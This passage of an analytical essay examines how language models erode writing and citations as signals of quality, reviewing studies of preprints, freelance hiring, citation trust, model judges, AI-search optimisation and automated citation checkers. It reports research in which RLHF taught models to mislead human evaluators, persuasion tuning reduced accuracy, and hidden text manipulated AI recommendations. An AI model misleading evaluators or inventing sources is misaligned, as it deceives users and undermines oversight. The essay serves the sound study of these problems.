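| Unassisted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Assisted | 20 of 80 (25%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All papers | 40 of 130 (31%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

An editor can learn almost nothing from the complexity of a paper's writing unless she knows whether the paper was assisted, because complexity is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other.

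### Publication as a measure of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often disguises weak science. But publication is an imperfect measure of quality. A preprint from January 2023 had 17 months to get published before the study ended, while one from May 2024 had one month. Journals in some fields, such as economics, often take years to publish a paper. The reversal remained after the team adjusted for each preprint's month and field.

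A harder problem is that referees read the prose before they judge the paper. If they recognised and disliked ChatGPT's style, the papers that sounded most like it would have done worst even if the research was just as good. Referees may also have overrated unassisted papers with elaborate writing.

The team repeated the analysis on 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference that publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, and found the same pattern. Using these scores avoids the problem of publication delays, but the referees also read the prose, so it could have influenced their scores. A better test would give referees a plain summary of each paper's methods and results, or check whether other researchers could reproduce the findings.

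Kusumegi and colleagues ran the detector only on abstracts, and they acknowledge that it almost certainly misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. Like the articles that Pangram flagged for Wiki Education, the assisted papers therefore probably overrepresent people who changed little of the model's text. The unassisted group must include some careful users of models.

Among the assisted papers, complexity may partly measure how much of the model's wording the author kept. The reversal would then mean that authors who revised least also tended to have weaker papers, not that complex wording had hidden the weakness from anyone. That would still be a problem for an editor who relies on polish, because the text authors worked on least would look the most impressive.

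We can be fairly confident that, among papers that show clear signs of language-model use, complex writing is no longer associated with a higher chance of publication. It's less clear how much of that is due to weaker research and how much to referees' dislike of the style.

### More papers and a wider range of sources

Some of the same study's findings support the optimists. After researchers began using models, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who didn't use them. The gains were largest for people who probably write in a second language. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

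These estimates may be too high. The study dates an author's adoption from the first paper the detector flagged, so people could only count as adopters while they were producing papers, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The figures also don't show whether the extra papers were any good.

Still, complex prose presumably used to reflect, in part, the writer's fluency in English. A biologist in Seoul who isn't fluent benefits when fluency matters less, even if editors now have less information for judging submissions.

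Adopters also cited a wider range of work. They cited about 12% more books, although the increase on SSRN was too small to distinguish from chance. The median age of their references fell by about four and a half months, and the works they cited were slightly less famous. These findings count against the fear that models would lead everyone to cite the same well-known papers.

People also seem to have opened these sources. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. After that, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to those who came through Google. Finding a wider range of sources is a benefit of models, but Kusumegi and colleagues didn't check whether the sources supported the claims attached to them.

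### Tailored proposals for freelance jobs

In hiring, researchers can see both who was chosen and how well they did the work. Galdin and Silbert used records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job description and understood the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The formula gives tailoring twice the weight:

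*score* = (18/28) × (2 × *tailoring points* + *other points*)

The score ranges from 0 to 18. A proposal got no points for tailoring if at least 96% of it matched another proposal by the same freelancer. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

The table compares jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

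| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as a typical rise in score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

A typical rise here means one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Scores varied more in the later period, so a typical rise was larger then. The effect of each extra point on hiring fell by almost two-thirds. So employers gave less weight to tailoring even though proposals still differed a good deal.

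The last row of the table is the most important for ranking, because it shows whether the marker predicted how well the work went. Before language models, a freelancer whose proposal scored three points higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the score didn't predict such a result at all. The later figure is based on only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before, but its margin of error is still far too small to include the old value.

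These figures cover only freelancers who were hired, which could distort the results. An employer who chose a freelancer with a generic proposal probably had some other reason to trust her, which would make tailoring look less useful than it was. But this distortion should have been stronger when employers gave more weight to tailoring, so it can't easily explain why the link disappeared.

Galdin and Silbert argue that tailoring had worked as a sign of effort. They measured the time between opening a job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before language models. Freelancers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to earn five stars. After accounting for this time, they found that the link between tailoring and five-star work was 41% weaker. So a signal can be useful even if it takes little effort, as long as careless people don't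 bother with it.

In the later period, freelancers who spent more time on an application were still more likely to do five-star work, but employers couldn't see how much time they had spent and could no longer infer it from the proposals. Among proposals written with Freelancer's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to score lower. Ranking these proposals by score would have tended to promote the ones people had spent the least time on.

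Galdin and Silbert estimated how this loss affects hiring by building a model of the market from the earlier data and removing the information in proposals. Employers in the simulation could still see prices, reputations and other details such as the freelancer's country. The most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth were hired 14% more often. Within the most able fifth, those with the highest costs lost the most because they couldn't cut their prices to compete.

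The simulation goes further than what happened on the website, where tailored proposals lost much, but not all, of their value. It also assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out any improvement that language models make to the work itself.

Employers in the simulation hired less able people, but average wages fell by about 5%, so employers were hardly affected overall. Readers of a social media feed get nothing similar to make up for worse posts.

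### What employers turned to instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same website around April 2023, when it introduced the AI tool for members on its more expensive plans. The study covers 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs over eight months. Because its website, period and method overlap with Galdin and Silbert's, the two studies aren't fully independent evidence. But Cui and colleagues could see more of how employers reacted.

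A cover letter's tailoring score was based on how many important words it shared with the job description. Using the tool raised this score by about 1.3 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written generic letters gained most from access to the tool, so the gap between good and bad letter writers shrank.

After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) became 52% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Callbacks only show what employers thought of the letters, but Galdin and Silbert's figures on five-star work suggest that employers were right to think less of them.

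Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and freelancers who still read every job description and wrote their own letters also got much less credit for it than before. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool. It fell by 36% for letters written without it, perhaps partly because some of those applicants had used ChatGPT.

The link fell by 51% for employers who had hired on the site before the tool arrived, and by 29% for newcomers. Social media readers rarely find out which posts were wrong, so they may adjust more slowly than someone who has paid for a website and seen whether it works.

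As tailoring lost its influence, employers relied more on a freelancer's record. The link between callbacks and the website's reputation score, which is based on past work and reviews, became 22% stronger. This is sensible for employers, but it puts newcomers, who have no reviews, at a disadvantage.

Reputation may also be a poor substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. That figure covers only the kind of ability that proposals could reveal, so employers may learn other useful things from a good record.

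Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science. If editors can no longer rely on the writing, they may pay more attention to authors' names and universities. Researchers outside the English-speaking world would then lose some of what they had gained. On social media, a platform that promoted accounts with a long record would similarly disadvantage the nurse who has just started posting.

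Cui and colleagues found no clear change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work. Optimists can fairly take this as a sign that the market coped, but the website has unusually many reviews and the study covers only the first few months. The figures would also look the same if employers had hired somewhat less able people who still finished the work.

Most people barely edited what the tool wrote. They sent more than 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same person spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average was 0.44%. People may have spent more time on jobs that suited them, so we can't be sure the editing helped.

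### An experiment in which writing help improved hiring

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) got a more encouraging result from an experiment on another online job market. The first version of their paper, which lists Wiles as van Inwegen (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), describes the method in detail.

In summer 2021 nearly half a million people joined the job market, and the researchers randomly gave half of them a tool that checked their résumés. It underlined mistakes in spelling, grammar and style and suggested corrections, but didn't write anything itself. About 195,000 of these people completed a résumé that the website approved. Within a month, 3.1% of those without the tool and about 3.3% of those with it had found work, so the tool increased the share who found work by 8%.

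They also earned higher hourly wages. Van Inwegen and colleagues put the difference at 8%, and the version published as *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* puts it at 10%. Employers gave both groups an average of 8.84 out of 10 in ratings that the workers never saw.

The researchers use these ratings to choose between two explanations of why good writing helps people get hired. On what they call the signaling view, employers take good writing as evidence of ability. On the clarity view, good writing helps employers understand the facts in a résumé, such as past work. Better-written résumés should lead to more jobs on either view. But if employers were using the writing as evidence of ability, the tool should have misled them, and some of the people they hired should have disappointed them. The researchers found no sign of this, so they favour the clarity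 view.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, only about 7% of the hired people who had used it were hired because of it, so the average rating would hardly change even if they were much worse than the rest. The 2023 version claims that the experiment could probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between their ratings and the others', but this seems inconsistent with its other figures. A difference of that size would lower the group's average rating by about 0.03 points, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.07. The experiment makes it unlikely that the extra people were a full standard deviation worse, but it could have missed a moderate difference.

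The tool also changed the résumés very little. The share of correctly spelled words rose from 96.40% to 96.49%, or roughly one more correct word in every 16 résumés of typical length. The worst spellers gained most, and other kinds of mistakes became rarer too, but good and bad writers must still have been easy to tell apart. Employers in 2021 had no particular reason to suspect that newcomers' résumés had become less informative. The experiment shows what happens when some people get a little help, which is very different from everyone being able to get a whole proposal written for them.

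### When better writing informs the reader

Van Inwegen and colleagues use a simple model to show how easier writing could help employers. In the model, good workers can reveal their ability by putting effort into a résumé, though this is harder for some than for others. Weak workers can't produce a convincing résumé however hard they try. If writing gets easier, more good workers show their ability, and employers can pick them out more easily.

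The assumption about poor workers is essential. It corresponds to the row in the table of 1,000 invented posts where the marker becomes easier to produce only for sound posts. A spellchecker nearly meets this condition, since it can tidy a description of someone's experience but can't supply the experience. A language model, by contrast, can write a confident plan for a job the applicant doesn't know how to do. Van Inwegen and colleagues themselves expect more capable tools to "ruin" writing as a signal, and the published version of their paper recommends only tools that don't generate text.

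Before ChatGPT, employers hiring freelancers were willing to pay more for tailoring, but not for the group of criteria that included clear English and a professional tone. That fits the idea that they were looking for signs of effort. It fits less well with the résumé experiment, where correcting the English was enough to get more people hired. One possible reason is that employers knew little about those newcomers apart from their résumés, so understanding them mattered more.

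Galdin and Silbert suggest that the outcome depends on why people write. A model can help people who want to inform give readers more useful information, but when people are competing to persuade, everyone has a reason to use one to look as good as possible. Employers who use a model to describe a job more fully want applicants to understand the job, whereas most applicants want to look like the best candidate whether they are or not.

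Both cases occur on social media. The nurse who adds references to sound advice about a drug makes her post easier to understand and check, much as the résumé tool helped workers with real experience. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive post against bus lanes is more like a freelancer competing for a job, because the model will help him whether or not he knows anything about the subject.

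## Can readers and automated judges tell form from substance when text is written to score well?

Someone who wants a persuasive post against bus lanes can ask a model for ten drafts, score them with a classifier like the platform's, and publish the one that scores highest. Few of the texts in the studies so far were selected this way, so the studies' error rates may be a poor guide to text written to rank well.

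An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a quarter of a model's drafts contain a striking statistic, and the classifier scores those drafts above the rest. The cited source supports the main claim in 40% of them and in 80% of the others, because sources rarely contain numbers as striking as the ones a model can make up. A user who posts the first draft will have a supported claim 70% of the time. If he instead generates ten drafts, there is a 94% chance that at least one contains a striking statistic. Posting the highest-scoring draft therefore lowers the share of supported claims to 42%, even though the model is the same and he may not have intended to mislead anyone.

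The same procedure would help if the classifier could detect support, because almost every batch of ten would contain a supported draft. Selection gives producers more of whatever the score rewards, so whether it improves the text depends largely on whether the readers and models that score the drafts can distinguish supported claims from claims that only look supported.

### What readers do with citations

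Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website, where GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, these were the top Google results for the answer's text, and for others they were links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

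Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one citation and five could be due to chance, so a writer who only wants to seem trustworthy may need just one.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is thin. In their main analysis, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points, a gain that could easily be chance given how widely the ratings vary.

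The gap between valid and random citations is also puzzling. Each citation was a number in brackets, and a random one looked the same as a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it to see the web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the people in each group, since only 87 saw random citations and 110 saw valid ones.

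People trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Checking may not have lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. People who had found a random link didn't trust the next few answers any less. The most useful finding for ranking is probably how rarely people checked. The participants were paid and may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem would.

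Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied people with questions of their own. On their website, two anonymous models with web search answered the same question and the user could vote for the better answer. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025 they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They analysed these with a standard formula for contests between pairs:

log(odds that answer A wins) = *a* − *b* + *βd*

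Here *a* and *b* are the general strengths of the two models, *d* is how much more of a given feature answer A has than the other answer, on a normalised scale, and *β* is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.21, so users tended to prefer answers with more citations.

In about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. One extra unit of supporting citations was associated with 34% higher odds of winning (*β* = 0.29), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations with 31% higher odds (*β* = 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

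These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more links. The irrelevant group included claims that departed only slightly from the source, so a reader might reasonably value some of those links. But if many users had opened the links before voting, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

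Readers do notice substance, though. Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, where they hid the citations. Overall the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the one with search, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual questions, however, users clearly preferred the version with search. The researchers think this was because its answers had precise dates, names and figures. Such details are useful when they are right, but a model can also write precise figures without searching.

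### Models as judges

A platform that ranks millions of posts will probably use a model to judge them. If the model is given only the post, it has no more information about the cited source than a reader who doesn't click the link.

Tests suggest that model judges share some of readers' weaknesses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a judge that openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. In a separate test of whether models could recognise such biases, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 each identified this one in 84% of cases, so a second model might catch some bad verdicts. It would still need to look up the references to tell which were fake.

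*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on model judges, lists a preference for long, authoritative-looking and well-formatted answers among the biases that all such judges share. A label alone can also change a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave models pairs of labelled texts and then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 percentage points towards whichever text was labelled 2025 rather than 1950, while Gemini's shifted by only 4. Judges also preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as model-written, and GPT-4o gave an even larger advantage to texts labelled "expert". These judges are all old by now, and newer models may be harder to fool, but a platform should test its own judge before relying on it.

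An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. Models answered controversial questions after reading two paragraphs, one arguing for yes and one for no. A paragraph won if the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers tried both orders, because order affects the answer, and altered paragraphs to see what changed the result. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, the models strongly favoured text that explicitly addressed the question, often giving this more weight than features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

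The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ. Wan's models had to answer a question, so a paragraph that answered it directly was useful. A judge has to grade quality, and references look like a sign of quality. If this explanation is right, references will matter more when a platform uses a model to grade how well sourced a post is than when a search engine uses the post to write an answer. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same texts for both tasks.

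If a model gives little weight to references, inventing one does little to help a page, but a careful writer gets little credit for finding a real one either. Wan and colleagues also asked models which paragraphs were convincing, and the replies had little to do with which paragraphs changed the models' answers. A platform therefore can't learn what influences its model's answers by asking it.

### Writing pages for AI search

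AI search engines find several web pages, and a model then writes one answer with links to them. Website owners try to get their pages into that answer, a practice that Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*.

For each question, the researchers took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. Their main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with later sentences counting less. The five shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose.

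| Change to the page | Its share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Added references | 24.6% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |

The claim that these methods raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the last row, because 27.2 is 41% more than 19.3. Fluent wording worked as well as references.

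Aggarwal and colleagues do not report checking whether the added material was true. In one of their examples, the rewritten version of a page about Swiss chocolate attributed a consumption figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132%. Another page's visibility rose by 66% after the rewriting added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots over ten years. The paper describes such changes as made "without adding any substantial new information", but a real survey and a real 70% increase would be substantial new information, and it would be a serious problem if either was made up.

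They repeated the test on 200 questions with Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, uploading the pages as files. Quotations raised the page's share from 24.1% to 29.1%. References raised it to 26.8%, but lowered the page's score on a second measure from 24.7 to 19.0. That measure is a model's estimate of qualities such as how relevant and influential the citation was.

Later work has mostly overturned the idea that these recipes work everywhere. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on more than 1,900 queries, covering product recommendations as well as questions, and measured whether the engine cited the rewritten page earlier. Most methods had little effect. According to Martinez, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and none of those was in question answering. Moving a page up the list given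 to the model had a much larger effect. These results don't directly contradict the 2023 figures, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier.

*Think Before Writing* (2026) is a closer comparison because it also measures visibility. On all three engines it tested, the simple rewriting methods did worse than leaving the page unchanged.

| Engine | Visibility of the original page | Visibility after simple rewriting |
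|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 10.9% to 12.2% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 4.6% to 5.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 5.2% | 2.8% to 3.7% |

The early experiments also began with pages that the search engine had already found. SAGEO Arena included the search itself. According to Martinez, rewriting the main text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the first 20 results, and the final answer cited 6% fewer pages. Adding a paragraph of statistics can therefore make a page less likely to be found, even if it makes the page more likely to be quoted once found.

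Adding statistics to everything no longer reliably works, which seems to support the optimists. But *Think Before Writing* also has its own method, which adjusts broader features of a page, searches for the combination with the best results, and nearly doubled visibility on Gemini. The fixed recipe failed, but searching for whatever the engine rewards worked, as it did in the example of the ten drafts. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) advises people who optimise pages to retest their strategies whenever the model changes, which is easy for anyone who has automated the search.

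Puerto and colleagues found that the gains shrank as more pages adopted the same method. If some of the added statistics are false, though, smaller gains don't undo the damage. Once every page has added statistics, no page has an advantage, but an owner who removes his may fall behind, so readers are left with the false ones.

### How common the practice is

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pages before and after optimisation and ran it on 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini search results. It flagged 8.9% of them. Among pages with a modification date, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

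The rise may be real, but the detector sometimes confuses optimised pages with ordinary model-written ones. In Chu and colleagues' own benchmark, even the improved version's false alarm rates for human-written and model-written pages differed by 10.8 percentage points. So it must have wrongly flagged at least 10.8% of one group, presumably the model-written pages. That is more than the share of pages it flagged in real search results. If the web contains more model-written pages every year, the flagged share would rise even if nobody optimised anything.

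On the pages the detector flagged, 69% of citations pointed to sources that had little editorial accountability or that readers would find hard to inspect. Such sources can still be right. Without the same figure for unflagged pages, it's hard to know whether 69% is unusual.

Chu and colleagues also describe how an operator can publish a false claim on one website and cite it from another. The citation would pass even a check of whether the source supports the claim, because the source was written to support it.

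### Training models on approval

Selection can also happen before a user types anything. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the chatbot's training then rewards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, the chatbot can improve its score by becoming more convincing.

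*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people evaluated answers and programs written by language models. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward that stood in for human approval. This training taught the models to persuade evaluators even when the models' answers or programs were wrong.

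To find out whether the reward was the cause, they also trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed all their tests. The models became correct more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question task, the training had not improved the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

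An answer can therefore win approval when it is wrong, or fail to win it when it is correct. A platform that ranked these answers by approval would have promoted some persuasive mistakes and buried some correct answers with poor explanations. The optimists have a fair point about the second group, because an answer that nobody can follow isn't much use to a reader, and a model that explained it better would be making a real improvement.

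The votes in Search Arena show how the same thing could happen with citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the data to train models that predict human preferences, perhaps together with objective measures of quality. A chatbot trained without such measures would learn that irrelevant links win nearly as much approval as supporting ones, and irrelevant links are easier to find. X's Community Writer already learns from raters' approval in a similar way.

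*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) measured people's attitudes after they discussed political issues with AI models. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions and compared different kinds of training. They also counted each model's claims and estimated their accuracy. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

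One possible reason is that a model pushed to persuade makes more claims, including some without good evidence. This would be the political version of the striking statistic. But the finding is a tendency across methods and doesn't mean accurate arguments can't persuade people.

The finding by Hackenburg and colleagues also does not contradict Burn-Murdoch's more encouraging results. He tested chatbots as companies had released them, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested what happens when someone tries to make models more persuasive. A campaign that wants votes or a company that wants customers has good reason to do that.

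### Whether honest producers gain more

Optimists can reply that honest people will use the same tools. The nurse with sound advice about a drug can have a model add the trial results she has in mind and put the answer in the first sentence, where a search engine will find it more easily. Martinez's survey partly supports this. It finds that relevance to the question and position in the results are the most dependable ways to gain visibility, and it recommends clear, verifiable pages that people and search engines can find.

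Aggarwal and colleagues argue that adding references could help small businesses, which can't easily get other websites to link to them. When they added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility on average, while the top page lost 30%. That would be a benefit if the fifth page deserved more attention. But links are also harder to produce than a sentence with a reference, so Google's ranking may have contained information that the rewriting removed. The experiment didn't grade the pages, so it doesn't show which effect was larger.

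Some researchers try to keep optimisation honest. The instructions in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) forbid the rewriting model to invent quotations, sources or numbers that nobody can verify. This is sensible but doesn't ensure that the model complies, and the paper leaves strictly faithful optimisation to future work. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures the page's visibility and the usefulness of the engine's answer, including whether the answer's citations support the claims attached to them. An answer that accurately repeated a page's invented statistic could still score well on that citation measure.

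Martinez proposes four conditions that an acceptable rewrite should meet: the facts stay true, the evidence is real, the page contains no hidden commands to the model, and its commercial purpose is clear. The third is necessary because some producers manipulate the model instead of trying to persuade. In one experiment he describes, text designed to manipulate the model's preferences raised the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%.

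The nurse is at a disadvantage if nobody enforces such conditions. She can try only the statistics that exist, while someone willing to invent them can try a hundred and keep the one that ranks best. But the inventor risks being caught, and the nurse knows details of her subject that he would have to guess. We can't tell from theory which matters more.

Optimisation tools increase the share of an answer drawn from sound pages only if they help those pages more than unsound ones. An answer has limited room, so if every page becomes more attractive to the search engine by the same proportion, the mix of sources stays the same. Suppose an answer relies equally on two sound pages and two unsound ones. If optimisation makes the sound pages 50% more attractive and the unsound ones 20%, sound pages will supply about 56% of the answer. If the gains are reversed, their share will fall to about 44%.

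Researchers could measure this by having experts sort a set of pages into sound and unsound ones. They would then run the same optimiser on each page twice, once with no restrictions and once using only evidence the experts have verified. If the unrestricted version gains no more visibility than the restricted one, producers lose no visibility by being honest, and the optimists' reply is strong. If it gains much more, the system rewards producers for making things up.

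The experiment would also need to vary how many producers of each kind use the tool, since people selling something may adopt it first. Readers could see the resulting answers and take a quiz on the facts, which would show whether a false statistic had changed what they believed. The optimiser should get several rounds to adapt to each judge, because a judge that detects bad pages in the first round may miss them once somebody has tuned the pages to its verdicts.

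## Can checking the substance become as cheap as producing the marker?

Readers seldom open the links under a claim, and a model given only the post can't judge the sources either. But a platform could use software to fetch each source and compare it with the claim, then reward posts only for citations that support the claim. The optimists' reply would then be much easier to defend, because the most obvious way to raise a post's score would be to find real support for it.

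The software wouldn't have to be very good. Take the invented case in which 600 of 1,000 posts are sound but nearly all 1,000 have a citation, so only 61% of the posts with citations are sound. Suppose the sound posts are the ones whose sources support them, and a checker correctly judges three out of four posts, both among the sound ones and among the rest. Of the posts with citations that pass, 83% will be sound, slightly more than the 80% before text became easy to produce. About 140 sound posts will fail, which is tolerable if failing means a lower place in the feed, but not if it means a ban.

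### Whether the source exists

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check, because a program needs only a database or a web request. The link checker that Rao and colleagues gave to three models is 83 lines long. It still couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, because of timeouts, paywalls and websites that block automated visitors. When the team tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only to software. The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

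Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker, which checks academic references by searching several databases, then the web for any it hasn't found. One scan of a conference's papers cost about four cents per paper.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter tool, which counts a reference as fake if the work doesn't exist or if details such as the title or authors don't match the record. In a test on references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine ones. It checks ten references in about 11 seconds.

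General-purpose models did much worse on the same references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine ones (1,379), although it had flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a test where the researchers made the fakes. A checker's results on tidy test data are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on real authors' references.

Even CiteAudit's false alarm rate of 5% is a problem when invented references are rare. If 0.39% of references are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, a check of 10,000 references would catch about 37 invented ones and wrongly flag about 510 genuine ones. CiteAudit would also catch references that give wrong details for real papers, which are probably more common than invented ones, but most of the authors it flagged would have invented nothing.

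### Whether the source supports the claim

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that also checks whether a cited source supports the claim. The table shows how well the tool did at each step. The figures come from different tests, some with fewer than 100 claims, so we can't multiply them to get an overall success rate.

| Step | What can go wrong | RefVerifier's result |
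|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | The citation covers only part of the sentence | Found 93% of citations in ten PDFs |
| Resolve the reference | The entry is garbled or incomplete | Matched all 145 citations in eight papers to the right entry |
| Fetch the source | The source is behind a paywall | Obtained 57.6% of 992 sources |
| Find the passage | The source uses different words | Found it for 68% of claims in full papers |
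| Judge support | The model misreads the passage | Agreed with people on 72% of claims when given the right passage |

Extracting a claim is harder than finding the sentence it is in. Suppose someone writes that bus lanes raised shops' sales, linking to the 2022 review, and shortened journeys, linking to a bus company's figures. A program that compares the whole sentence with the review will report an error, because the review doesn't mention journeys. In *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model first rewrote each claim to keep only the part that the source was supposed to support. This raised the main accuracy score by 0.10 to 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because the program then found better passages.

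Badly extracted text makes it harder for software to resolve a reference. This was the main reason checks failed in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. In the worst-affected paper in that study, automated checks couldn't confirm 58.8% of the citations.

RefVerifier failed most often when fetching sources. It obtained 86% of the sources cited in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy, and 113 had one that the software missed. About 7% of the files it downloaded were the wrong paper.

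If a platform rewards a post only when it can confirm that the cited source supports it, a post that cites a paywalled medical journal will rank below one that cites a free blog. If the platform assumes that sources it can't open support the post, anyone who wants to avoid the check can cite something behind a paywall.

Paraphrase makes the passage harder to find. The review might report on page 40 that "retail turnover" increased without ever using the words "shops" or "sales". RefVerifier found the right passage for 98% of claims when it had to search only an abstract.

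Some claims also depend on several sources. If one page gives a company's launch date and another gives how much money it raised, only the two together support a sentence containing both facts. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a method for training research agents, handles this by having a model judge the sources separately and then together.

The judging model makes mistakes even when it is given the right passage. How a platform treats partial support matters a great deal, because RefVerifier agrees with people 72% of the time when "partially supported" counts as supported, but 32% when it counts as insufficient information. In a test of the whole process on eight papers, RefVerifier gave the same verdict as a human annotator for 71% of citations. It most often erred by being too cautious, answering "partially supported" in 25 cases where the annotator chose "supported".

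These figures are close to the three out of four in the invented example, but they may overstate how well the checkers work. Most citations are accurate, so software can get a high overall score while missing many of the inaccurate ones. He and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to accurate citations, minor errors and major errors. Their best automated result was 0.69, and even with claims and passages prepared by people, no model scored above 0.75.

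### Checking inside a research agent

The company that runs a research agent can avoid the paywall problem, because the agent's log contains the pages it read. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used such logs to find where citation mistakes arise in three open-source systems. In these systems some models search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. When a sentence in the report lacked support, a judging model compared it with what the orchestrator had received. If the two matched, the judging model went back to check the model that had supplied the orchestrator.

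The three systems supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the sentences that needed a citation. In the best one, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors, mostly by dropping or misplacing citations. The worst one repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of another model's notes. In the other, they told it not to use anything without a citation. Each fix raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 questions. This is encouraging, but with standard errors of about four points, the true gain could be much smaller. The judge's verdicts also matched people's on only 76% of 50 sentences.

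A log can also help show whether the writer used the source. A platform that receives only the finished post has no log unless it asks for one.

### What a check costs

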